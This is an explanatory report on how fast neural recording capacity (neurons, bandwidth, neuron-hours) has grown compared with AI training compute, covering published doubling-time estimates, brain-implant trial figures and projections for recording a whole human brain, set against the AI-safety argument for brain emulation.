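# Growth of neural recording data compared with growth of machine learning compute

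## What is being compared?

Neural recording is the measurement of activity in a living brain. The number of neurons that neuroscientists record at once has grown roughly exponentially over the past few decades. The computing that companies use to train AI models has also grown exponentially, and faster. People compare the two trends because of an idea in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. The idea is that powerful AI trained on recordings of human brains might be safer than the kind companies build now. This only helps if the recordings exist before companies build transformative AI with their current approach, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often ask instead about narrower milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual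 work as well as people can.

### Why the order matters

*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a meeting in Berkeley where about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders discussed speeding up brain technology for this purpose. Expected dates for AGI had moved closer, and the organisers hoped faster development would produce software intelligence derived from humans before an unaligned AGI (one that does not share human aims) became possible.

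The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons in 2014 why such software would be safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. People have long practice at reasoning about other people, so they could reason about an emulated one. An emulation would start out with human motives and values. And emulation takes brute force, with heavy spending on scanners and recording equipment, so outsiders could see it coming and prepare. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three reasons. Nobody has practice with minds that run much faster than their own, human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and a crude early emulation might help to build the next one, so progress could still be sudden. They still think the idea is sound, because an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

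The point about brute force also explains why people study growth curves. How fast the machinery improves is a fair guide to when emulation could arrive if emulation depends mostly on that machinery, but a poor guide if it depends on an unexpected insight.

Some people reject the premise that whole brain emulation would make the AI transition safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, finds the safety case weak because emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI and would cost far more to run for the same amount of thinking. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a more serious concern: developing a whole emulation would require producing partial ones first, and these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. We can work out the timing without settling that dispute, but the timing matters much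 less if the sceptics are right.

### Emulation, simulation and what lies between

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between simulation and emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal workings can be anything. An emulation produces the same outputs by reproducing the original's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail.

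Their example is a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) trained on one person's diary. The model could pick up the person's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. This is because a diary contains little information about the brain that produced it, and a great many different brain states could have produced the same pages.

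A model is an emulation if it reproduces some of a brain's real dynamics, even if it predicts badly. A model with nothing brain-like inside is still a simulation, however well it mimics the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires a biologically faithful emulation to have a verified connectome (a map of the neurons and the synapses, or junctions, between them), detailed models of each neuron, connections that grow and disappear, chemical signalling, and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal meets this standard.

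Low-fidelity, or "lo-fi", emulation trains a model to imitate a person or animal from recordings of brain activity and behaviour, without a full wiring map. It aims to provide much of the benefit of full emulation. Mitelut's *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading* presents it as a goal that might be reached sooner than recording every neuron in a nervous system. Mineault and colleagues describe a version that they call an embodied digital twin. To build one, researchers first train a network to predict upcoming neural activity from earlier activity, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then connect the network to a simulated body with simulated senses and train it further in a virtual world, where it encounters situations that the recordings didn't cover.

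Mineault and colleagues take a formal target for this from Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation. Let x(t) be the state of the brain and body at time t, including variables such as firing rates and limb positions. Given the state at a starting time T₀, the model should predict x(t) at every later time to within some margin ε. Taken literally, this is probably hopeless over long periods, because small errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts. Mineault and colleagues suggest judging the model by its predictions in the short run and by its general patterns of behavior in the long run, much as a climate model is judged. Over the long run, a virtual beaver would need to behave as beavers generally do, without reproducing what the real beaver did on a particular day.

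Parts of this already work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that other researchers trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network has a shared core plus sections fitted to each animal. When the researchers kept the core fixed and retrained only the fitted sections, they could combine data from eight mice, and the network predicted better than networks built from scratch for each mouse. It models only one sense in one brain region, which is far less than a whole mouse.

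By the strict definition, a low-fidelity emulation is a simulation, because nothing forces its internal workings to match the brain's. Training it on neural recordings moves it towards emulation, because they measure the mechanisms that produce behaviour and so should rule out many models that a diary would allow. Mineault and colleagues hope that these recordings will also rule out unsafe models, but say this premise needs careful examination. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, in The Transmitter, gives a reason for doubt. Language models that have processed only text, never sound, can predict activity in brain regions that handle low-level features of speech. So a model can predict brain activity well while sharing very little with the brain's mechanisms. Bostrom's reasons apply to detailed copies of people, and whether they also apply to this looser kind of model is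 an open question.

Modelling a particular person is harder still. Dan Yamins, a Stanford neuroscientist who works on networks trained on brain data, says in Stanford's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that this is well beyond present capacities.

### Ways of recording a brain

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron for as long as the animal lives, but real methods miss most of these spikes.

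Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes millisecond by millisecond, but each signal sums the activity of millions of neurons.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with neural activity. It covers the whole human brain in blocks of about one cubic millimetre, and each block averages the signal from tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Schons compares the loss of detail to shrinking a sharp phone video to a single grey pixel.

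Electrophysiology with electrodes inside the brain records the spikes of single neurons with millisecond precision. The electrodes reach only nearby neurons, typically hundreds to a few thousand, and implanting them requires surgery and damages some tissue.

Calcium imaging films fluorescent indicators that light up when neurons are active. Researchers have used it to follow about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex. At 1 to 30 frames a second, it blurs or misses individual spikes. It also requires genetically modifying the neurons, so Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unusable in people for now. Voltage imaging, a newer optical method, is fast enough to resolve spikes but covers smaller volumes.

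The methods that can cover a whole human brain therefore cannot resolve single neurons, and the one method that can do so in a living person samples only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

### Counting the data

The most common measure of progress is the number of neurons recorded at once. Electrode recordings are often measured in channels instead, where one channel is the signal from one electrode. The usual approximation is one neuron per channel, but it is rough. Schons estimates that an implant with 1,024 electrodes yields between 300 and 1,200 neurons.

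Recording bandwidth is the number of neurons recorded multiplied by the samples taken from each per second. Zanichelli and colleagues cap the sampling rate at 200 per second because electrodes can sample much faster and would otherwise compare too favorably with imaging.

Unlike those two measures, a third, the neuron-hour, includes time. It is one neuron recorded for one hour. The table applies all three measures to recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The length and speed of the mouse recording come from Schons, and the bandwidths and neuron-hours come from simple multiplication. Neuropixels are thin silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites, and the N1 is the implant that the company Neuralink has placed in paralysed volunteers.

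| Recording | Neurons at once | Bandwidth (samples per second) | Time | Neuron-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels in a person during surgery | about 100 | 20,000 | 10–20 minutes | 17–33 |
| Calcium imaging of mouse visual cortex | about 75,000 | 450,000–750,000 | about 2 hours | 150,000 |
| Neuralink N1, three people together | 1,024 channels each | about 205,000 per person | over 4,900 hours | up to about 5 million |

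The mouse recording has about seventy times as many neurons as a single Neuralink implant, but the implants have recorded about thirty times as many neuron-hours. A recording of a million neurons would have to run for five hours to match them. The Neuralink figure is generous, since it counts every hour of use as an hour of recording and every electrode as a neuron. Even after a large discount, the comparison shows that the number of neurons recorded at once is not a measure of the total amount of data. For scale, Mineault and colleagues found roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals in open archives, and ten datasets held more than 94 percent of the neuron-hours in the largest archive they examined.

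AI developers instead measure data in tokens, the units that a language model processes, which are usually words or pieces of words. Rao reports an estimate by Patrick Mineault that a million hours of neural data correspond to about a trillion tokens. That is about a million tokens per hour, or 280 per second. The conversion is convenient but somewhat suspect, because an hour of recording from a hundred neurons contains far less data than an hour from a hundred thousand.

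A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP performed per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### From a growth rate to a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2 raised to the power t divided by the doubling time. Turning that around gives the waiting time for any target:

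years to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Suppose researchers can record 1,000 neurons today, want to record 8,000, and double the number every five years. An eightfold increase takes three doublings, so they wait 15 years.

In this formula, errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the target. If the researchers need 16,000 neurons instead of 8,000, they wait one more doubling, or 20 years in all. If the doubling time is ten years instead of five, the wait for 8,000 goes from 15 years to 30. The difference is larger for a millionfold gap, which takes about twenty doublings. Being wrong about the target by a factor of two still changes the wait by only one doubling, while being wrong about the doubling time by one year changes it by about 20 years. Growth rates given in other forms can be converted to doubling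 times. For example, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports a fivefold increase per decade in data acquisition since the 1980s, which is a doubling about every 4.3 years.

Total neuron-hours follow the same formula if the amount recorded each year also keeps doubling at a steady rate. All of this assumes that exponential growth continues, and the formula has no term for a physical limit.

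### Two inputs, and no measure of ability

The main weakness of the comparison is that neural data and training compute are both inputs to a model, and neither measures what the model can do. A laboratory could record a hundred times more neurons and still gain little if they were the wrong neurons or if the animal sat still the whole time. A neuron-hour of noisy imaging also counts the same as a neuron-hour of clean spikes. Mineault and colleagues note that models of neural activity tend to improve by a constant step each time the data grow by a constant factor, so exponential growth in recordings may produce only linear gains in prediction. Nobody knows how many of those steps lie between a model that predicts the visual cortex well and one that thinks like a person.

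There is also no agreed number of FLOP that would produce transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. Neural recordings and compute are not really rivals, because a low-fidelity emulation has to be trained on the same sort of chips as any other large model. Cheaper compute therefore helps both brain emulation and transformative AI, although it cannot supply missing recordings.

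To compare the two routes, one has to estimate when each would reach its goal, rather than compare a doubling of recorded neurons directly with a doubling of FLOP. For the brain route, this requires a growth rate and a guess at how much data is enough, and the guess is much less certain than the growth rate.

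## How fast has neural recording grown?

Estimates of how long neural recording takes to double range from two years to seven and a half. They differ because researchers have studied different recording methods and periods and used different statistical models. The projected date of a complete recording of a human brain shifts by more than a century depending on which estimate is used.

### The 2011 growth law

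The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published the best-known estimate in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). They reported that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. They likened this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* describes an earlier analysis of 56 studies, beginning with the single-electrode recordings of the 1950s. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the largest number of neurons recorded in each era lay close to a straight line, which indicates steady exponential growth. The number doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. This rate was estimated from the data rather than derived from theory. It reflected decades of progress in making electrodes,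 packing wires together, and storing and moving data, and it could change if any of that sped up or stalled.

Stevenson and Kording forecast that if the trend continued, physiologists would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, or by about 2026. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) gives about 250 neurons for the electrode arrays of the time, and going from 250 to 1,000 takes two doublings, or 15 years at that rate.

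Stevenson and Kording also extended the trend to the whole human brain. According to Yongjia, on a Delft University of Technology blog, they estimated that it would take 220 years to reach about 100 billion neurons. At 7.4 years per doubling, that is about 30 doublings, which implies a starting point of roughly 100 neurons. Musacchio reports that Stevenson and Kording accepted that this sounded absurd, but pointed out that similar extrapolations in computing once had too.

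Kording told MIT Technology Review that "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's law die," in an article that the Kavli Nanoscience Institute at Caltech reposted as *BRAIN Initiative high fidelity brain computer interface*. The record then was about 500 neurons. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was about to spend $60 million on technology to record a million neurons within four years. Reaching that target would have required 11 doublings, or one every four and a half months. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still put the best electrode recordings at several thousand neurons, so electrodes missed DARPA's target by a factor of at least a hundred.

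### How the forecast turned out

The more modest forecast of 1,000 neurons came true early. The Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain's *Coming Soon* (April 2017) described Neuropixels probes that could record hundreds of cells. It also described a graduate student preparing to implant more than 1,000 electrodes in a rat. *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms* (2023) cites Neuropixels recordings of about 1,000 neurons. Musacchio considers recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons routine today.

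The number of neurons recorded with electrodes grew faster than forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a rise from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. Taking those as 300 and 5,000 gives about four doublings in 17 years, or one every 4.2 years. This is a rough estimate because the endpoints are vague, but it would be hard to choose plausible values that give a doubling time as long as 7.4 years.

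Published counts can overstate how many neurons were recorded at once. A standard Neuropixels probe has 960 electrodes but can read only 384 of them at a time (Chen and Pesaran, 2021, *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience*). Researchers using two newer probes collected signals from more than 6,000 sites in a single mouse by switching between groups of sites, so the number of sites isn't the number of neurons recorded at once. Some headline totals also combine neurons from several animals, such as the about 30,000 neurons that one study recorded with Neuropixels across many mice.

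Even for a fixed set of recording sites, the neuron count depends on spike sorting, the software step that works out which spikes came from which neuron. Sorting is needed because several neighbouring sites usually pick up the same neuron, and each site picks up several neurons. It still requires a lot of manual correction. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, note that researchers do not agree on how to do it, and that it favours neurons with large or frequent spikes. Two laboratories could reasonably get different counts from the same recording. This has little effect on a trend that covers sixty years, because a count that is wrong by a factor of two moves a point by only one doubling.

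### Why later fits give faster growth

Stevenson has kept adding new studies to the data on his lab's page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. The page still gives a doubling time of about seven years, though he has elsewhere revised the estimate to six. Urai and colleagues added newer electrode recordings and plotted imaging recordings on the same chart. They extended the 2011 line rather than fitting a new one, and concluded that its prediction had held, while calcium imaging had grown faster. Chen and Pesaran, who also used Stevenson's updated data, describe growth in electrode recordings as "near or faster than exponential".

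If growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time is shrinking, and a single straight line won't show that. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had asked why anyone should expect a straight line. In 2021 Patrick Mineault took up the question on his blog, xcorr. He used the data that Urai and colleagues collected, kept only the electrode recordings, and fitted them in two ways.

His simpler fit, a Poisson regression (a standard model for counts), gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. He then tried a double exponential, whose growth rate rises over time. It fit the data much better by eye and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years.

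The estimates of 7.4, 6 and 4.5 years differ partly because of newer data, but much of the difference comes from how each method weighs its errors. Suppose a study recorded y neurons and the fitted curve predicts μ. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms by minimising the sum of (log y − log μ)², so only the ratio of y to μ matters. A study with 10 neurons where the line predicts 20 counts exactly as much as a study with 1,000 where the line predicts 2,000. In a Poisson regression, each study's influence on the fit depends on the difference, y − μ, so the study with 1,000 neurons has a hundred times the influence of the study with 10.

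A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there were only four studies:

| Year | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 1 |
| 1980 | 4 |
| 2000 | 30 |
| 2020 | 1,000 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four neuron counts gives a doubling time of 6.1 years. A Poisson regression on the same counts gives 4.2 years. The Poisson regression has to come close to the count of 1,000, but it can be badly wrong about the early studies because they contain so few neurons. It predicts about a twentieth of a neuron in 1960. Mineault's Poisson curve also fit early recordings poorly.

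The two methods give different doubling times because growth in the made-up series sped up, from a doubling every ten years to a doubling every four, and they average over that change differently. Neither is wrong, since the series has no single doubling time. Giving recent studies more weight, as the Poisson regression in effect does, makes sense for predicting the next few decades, but the estimate then depends heavily on a handful of very large recordings.

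I would not put much trust in the precision of the 3.6-year figure, whose 95 percent interval runs only from 3.5 to 3.7 years.

The interval is valid only if the Poisson model is right. Under that model, a predicted count of 1,000 should vary by only about 32 in either direction, but real laboratories differ by far more.

Mineault also projected that electrode recordings would average a million neurons in 2045, which depends on the acceleration continuing. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 years, 1,000 neurons per recording in 2021 would grow to about 100,000 by 2045. Reaching a million would require either starting from 10,000 or a doubling time that keeps shrinking, as it does in the double exponential. Mineault warned that ceilings or new techniques could make the result much lower or higher.

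Stevenson then redid the analysis with slightly different models and got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. That range overlaps with Mineault's simpler fit but not with his 3.6-year estimate. Given Stevenson's range and the rough 4.2 years from Zanichelli and colleagues' endpoints, a doubling time of four to five and a half years seems the fairest reading of recent electrode data.

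The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting year. Stevenson starts around 1950, when multi-electrode recording began, although the earliest simultaneous recording he lists is from 1929. Growth from one neuron in 1950 to 500 in the mid-2010s gives a doubling time of about seven years, while starting from the first single-neuron recordings in the 1920s gives about ten.

Record neuron counts also differ from what laboratories ordinarily achieve. Setting a record depends partly on patience. The team at Duke University that reached about 500 neurons in a monkey did it by painstakingly inserting bundles of thin wires. Stevenson asks readers to email him studies he has missed, and people may be more likely to send in a record than a routine experiment. For training a model of a brain, what many laboratories can record every week probably matters more than what one laboratory managed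 once, and the published curves show little about routine recording.

### Imaging has grown faster, in jumps

For optical imaging, Mineault found a doubling time of slightly under two years. The counts varied too much for a Poisson model, so he used a negative binomial, which allows for extra scatter. His attempt to estimate the amount of scatter from the data did not converge, so he set it by hand. He warned that the result could change a lot with more data. Still, it agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues, who describe a rise in calcium imaging from a few thousand neurons in 2008 to about a million. Growing from 3,000 to a million in 17 years takes 8.4 doublings, or one about every two years.

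Mineault's explanation is that neuroscientists benefit from technology developed for other markets. Phone cameras and fibre-optic networks made good light sensors very cheap, but nobody was mass-producing brain electrodes.

Borthwick's *One Million Brain Cells and Counting* reports that the million-neuron recording came from Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University. The team imaged a slab of mouse cortex about 5.4 by 6 millimetres across and half a millimetre deep, roughly twice a second. The recorded neurons are about 1 percent of those in the mouse's whole brain and, according to the preprint of a review by Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), about a tenth of those in its cortex.

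Researchers can record a much larger share of the neurons in smaller animals. In 2013 Misha Ahrens and colleagues recorded about 80 percent of the 100,000 neurons in the brain of a nearly transparent larval zebrafish. Researchers have recorded roughly half of the 300 or so neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

The record has barely moved since the mouse recording in 2021. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still gave about one million neurons as the most recorded in mouse cortex. If the record had doubled every two years, it would have reached about four million. Because the record grows in jumps, four years is too short a time to refute the trend, but the slowdown is a reason not to rely on a two-year doubling for decades. They set 100 million neurons as a challenge for the coming decade, which would take a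 doubling every year and a half. They also warn that physical limits may eventually cap the number.

### Counting samples as well as neurons

Because calcium imaging blurs or misses individual spikes, some neuroscientists don't count it towards Stevenson's law at all.

Recording bandwidth, with its cap of 200 samples per second, puts both methods on one scale. Zanichelli and colleagues used it to redraw the chart from Urai and colleagues. The table below gives the recording bandwidth of some of the recordings above, assuming 1,000 neurons for a typical large electrode recording.

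| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 80,000 | 0.8 | 64,000 |
| Electrodes | 1,000 | 200 (capped) | 200,000 |
| Mouse cortex, calcium imaging | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Every neuron in a mouse brain | 100 million | 200 | 20 billion |
| Every neuron in a human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17 trillion |

The electrode recording of a thousand neurons has three times the bandwidth of the recording of nearly the whole zebrafish brain. The mouse recording covers 1 percent of the brain's neurons but reaches only 0.01 percent of the bandwidth of a full recording. Imaging faster usually means imaging fewer neurons. Voltage imaging may ease this trade-off. The number of neurons it can record has grown from hundreds to tens of thousands since 2008, and 20,000 neurons at 200 frames a second would have twice the bandwidth of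 the million-neuron recording. So far, voltage imaging recordings are short, and the largest come from larval zebrafish.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that bandwidth has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. Yet their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, gives a fivefold rise per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, bandwidth would have grown only about 15-fold between 2008 and 2025.

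The two figures are consistent if growth sped up. Fivefold growth per decade from 1980 to 2025 multiplies to a factor of about 1,400. If a factor of 100 came after 2008, the other factor of 14 came in the 28 years before. Those factors imply a doubling every 7.4 years before 2008, the same as Stevenson and Kording's figure, and every 2.6 years afterwards. The exact match is partly luck, since starting in 1985 instead of 1980 gives a pre-2008 doubling time of 8.7 years. The summary's term "data acquisition capabilities" may also cover more than recording bandwidth.

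The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports about 100 times more recorded neurons than 25 years ago, a doubling every 3.8 years. This third figure is for neurons rather than bandwidth, but the period includes some of the slower years, so one would expect it to fall roughly between the other two.

Much of the speed-up in the combined curve since 2008 came from imaging overtaking electrodes, which were also improving. To keep the doubling time at 2.6 years, researchers would have to keep improving imaging at the same rate or find another method that overtakes it.

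### How long until a whole human brain?

This calculation assumes that researchers can record 10,000 neurons with electrodes today, which is generous because the best recordings reach several thousand. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many, so recording them all would take about 23 doublings. With imaging, starting from a million neurons, it would take about 16.4. The table shows how long these doublings would take if each doubling time stays constant.

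| Starting point | Doubling time | Basis | Years to 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 neurons, electrodes | 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 170 |
| 10,000 neurons, electrodes | 5.6 years | Stevenson's slowest refit | 129 |
| 10,000 neurons, electrodes | 4.5 years | Mineault's Poisson fit | 104 |
| 10,000 neurons, electrodes | 3.6 years | Mineault's double exponential | 83 |
| 1 million neurons, imaging | 2 years | Mineault's imaging fit, rounded | 33 |

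Starting from 1,000 neurons instead of 10,000 would add 25 years at the slowest rate and 12 years at the fastest electrode rate. So even with the most favourable electrode fit, full coverage arrives in the next century unless the doubling time keeps falling.

Sumner Norman, who works on brain-computer interfaces, gave much earlier dates in an online discussion of AI alignment, but they don't follow from his assumptions. He gave 2030 for recording every neuron in a mouse brain and 2104 for a human brain. He used the 7.4-year doubling time and a starting point of 10,000 neurons, and assumed 100 million neurons for a mouse and 100 billion for a human. With those figures, a mouse brain takes 13.3 doublings, or 98 years, and a human brain takes 23.3 doublings, or 172 years. Counting from the early 2020s, that is about 2120 for the mouse and the 2190s for the human.

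The 74-year gap between Norman's two dates is correct, because a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. The error must be in his starting point, and it makes both dates about ninety years too early. Norman thinks electrodes can't scale to a whole brain at all, because they destroy too much tissue, so he was not using the dates to argue that electrodes would reach that scale soon.

For the mouse, Urai and colleagues estimate two decades to a century. Norman's inputs give a figure close to a century. If the number of neurons imaged doubled every two years, it would grow from one million to 100 million in about 13 years, so the two-decade estimate allows for some slowing.

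The estimate that imaging could record a whole human brain in 33 years is the most optimistic here and the least reliable. It extrapolates from a record set in the top half-millimetre of mouse cortex to a brain nearly a thousand times larger, and the method requires genetically modified neurons. Mineault thought recording every neuron in a human brain within 25 years was unlikely with electrodes but perhaps possible with light, if progress continued at the same pace and someone solved the scattering of light in tissue. Even then, doubling every two years for 25 years would raise the count from a million neurons to about six billion, far fewer than a human brain contains.

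The calculation also assumes that two samples a second is enough. Imaging a million neurons at that rate gives the same bandwidth as recording 10,000 neurons by electrode at the 200-sample cap. Measured by bandwidth, imaging therefore needs the same 23 doublings as electrodes, which would take 46 years at a two-year doubling time, or 59 years at 2.6 years, the average for recording bandwidth since 2008.

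## How fast is recording from human brains growing?

The published growth curves are based mostly on recordings from animals. The million-neuron recording came from a mouse, the recording of a nearly complete brain from a larval zebrafish, and the 500-neuron electrode record of the 2010s from a monkey. In people, the largest implants in everyday use have 1,024 electrodes, about a thousandth of the number of neurons in the mouse recording, so matching that number would take ten doublings. Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping the wiring of ever larger brains is becoming feasible, but recordings of single cells will cover only a limited part of those brains for the foreseeable future.

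A human curve has to be built from its factors:

neuron-hours = people recorded × channels per person × hours per person

Because the factors multiply, the number of doublings in the total is the sum of the doublings in each factor, with a halving counted as minus one. If the number of people recorded doubles while the hours per person halve, the total doesn't change. Since 2024, nearly all the growth has come from recording more people.

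### Recordings made in hospital

Doctors put electrodes into the brains of some people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. These patients stay in hospital for days or weeks with the electrodes in place, and some volunteer for experiments. Researchers also record for a few minutes at a time during brain operations.

These recordings add few neuron-hours. If a hospital recorded 50 neurons from a monitoring patient around the clock for ten days, it would collect 12,000 neuron-hours. An implant with 1,024 electrodes collects that many in three days if its owner uses it for four hours a day. Neuropixels recordings during surgery yield at most 33 neuron-hours each, which the same implant collects in two minutes.

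Hospital recordings reach parts of the brain that the commercial implants do not, such as regions involved in memory. But doctors remove the electrodes once they have found the source of the seizures, so the recordings can't get much longer. Growth would have to come mainly from more patients or better probes.

Epilepsy research also provides a way to test new implants. In 2025, Paradromics, a company in Texas, temporarily placed its Connexus implant in a person for the first time, as part of epilepsy research at the University of Michigan. The company placed its first long-term implant in 2026.

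### The number of people with long-term implants

Academic groups have implanted electrode arrays in paralysed volunteers since 2004, mostly to let them control a computer. Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024, according to Axios' *How Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip got approval for a human trial* (2024), and has since published more figures than its competitors.

Most of the counts in the table below are Neuralink's own, as reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours* and Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The count for June 2026 is less reliable because it comes from a post on X, repeated in Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026).

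| Date | People with a Neuralink implant | Total hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 | |
| Early 2025 | 3 | over 4,900 |
| June 2025 | 7 | |
| September 2025 | 12 | over 15,000 |
| January 2026 | 21 | |
| June 2026 | 26 | |
| October 2026 | | over 50,000 |
| November 2026 | "30+" | |

The number of participants grew from three to twelve in about eight months of 2025, doubling every four months. Growth then slowed, with the number rising from 21 to 30 between January and November 2026, a doubling time of about 19 months. If "30+" meant 35, the doubling time would still be about 14 months.

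Neuralink added nine people in the four and a half months before late January 2026 and five in the nearly five months after. Enrolment therefore appears to have slowed, although Basenor took the 26th patient as a sign that it had sped up.

Even the slower rate overstates the growth of the whole field, because Neuralink started from zero. *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (Neurotech Reports, June 2025) placed the company far behind earlier entrants in the number of people implanted. If, for example, other groups had implanted 50 people before 2024, adding 30 more would raise the total to 80, about two-thirds of a doubling in nearly three years.

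Paradromics is at the stage Neuralink had reached in early 2024. The University of Michigan placed the company's implant in its first long-term participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, and researchers will follow her for six years. By September 2026 she could use the implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone, according to Paradromics (2026). In October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company drop a rule that participants must live within a four-hour drive of a study site. Paradromics can now recruit across the country, but only through three medical centres.

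Academic work faces a separate funding problem. Much of the basic neuroscience in the United States depends on the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that its budget fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024 and by another $81 million in 2025, leaving less than half of the original sum.

### Channels per person have stood still

The first volunteers in 2004 had arrays of about 100 electrodes. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024, on 64 flexible threads. That is 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one every six years, close to the pace of electrode recording in animals. But two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the electrode count has not increased since. In autumn 2026, Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* still listed 1,024 electrodes for Telepathy, Neuralink's N1-based product.

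An implant can also record from fewer electrodes than it contains. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that most of the threads in Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had come loose about a month after his surgery. Arbaugh said the company told him that only about 15 percent had stayed in place. His brain had moved inside his skull up to three times as much as Neuralink expected.

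Arbaugh has used his implant for more hours than anyone else, over 9,000 by October 2026. That would be 9.2 million neuron-hours counting all 1,024 electrodes, but it is about 1.4 million counting only 15% of them, or about 150. His cursor control is a bad guide to how many neurons the implant can record, because software changes restored much of what he could do with it.

Neuralink responded by planning to insert threads about eight millimetres deep instead of three to five. According to Tesla Mag, the company claims that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The usual approximation of one neuron per electrode is therefore more reasonable for later participants than for Arbaugh.

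### Hours per person may be falling

People use these implants for many hours a day. In early 2025, Neuralink's three participants averaged 6.5 hours of independent use a day, according to a company post quoted by The Debrief. By September, the company reported 15,000 hours over 2,000 days of use, or 7.5 hours a day. Arbaugh has used his implant for 9,000 hours, about nine hours a day since his surgery, and one medical student uses his for up to 17 hours a day.

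Research arrays can reach similar figures when the volunteer takes the system home. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used his implant without researchers present for about 3,800 hours over two years, a little over five hours a day, and worked full time with it.

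The newer Neuralink totals suggest a lower average per participant. From September 2025 to October 2026, the total rose from about 15,000 hours to about 50,000, or roughly 90 hours a day across all participants. The table implies an average of about 22 participants over that period, so each contributed around four hours a day. Twelve people at 7.5 hours a day would also have produced 90 hours a day. On these figures, the company more than doubled its participants without clearly collecting data faster.

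This calculation is rough, because the company publishes round numbers preceded by "over" and may not have counted hours the same way each time. If the decline is real, possible explanations are that the earliest volunteers were the keenest and that some later ones stopped or became too ill.

Nobody can be recorded for more than 24 hours a day, so daily recording time per person can double at most 2.6 more times from four hours, and reaching that limit would require recording people while they sleep. The number of people and the number of channels have no limit that close.

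Recording hours also add up only while the electrodes keep working. Arbaugh's implant has lasted more than two and a half years. Paradromics (2026) reported stable signals for more than four years from electrodes like those in its own implant, but in two sheep.

### What is in the largest datasets

The table lists large recent collections of invasive recordings, meaning those made with electrodes inside the brain.

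| Collection | Recorded from | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, October 2026 | about 30 people | over 50,000 |
| UC Davis home user, June 2026 | 1 person | about 3,800 |
| *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, 2025 | over 30 monkeys and people | 2,000 |

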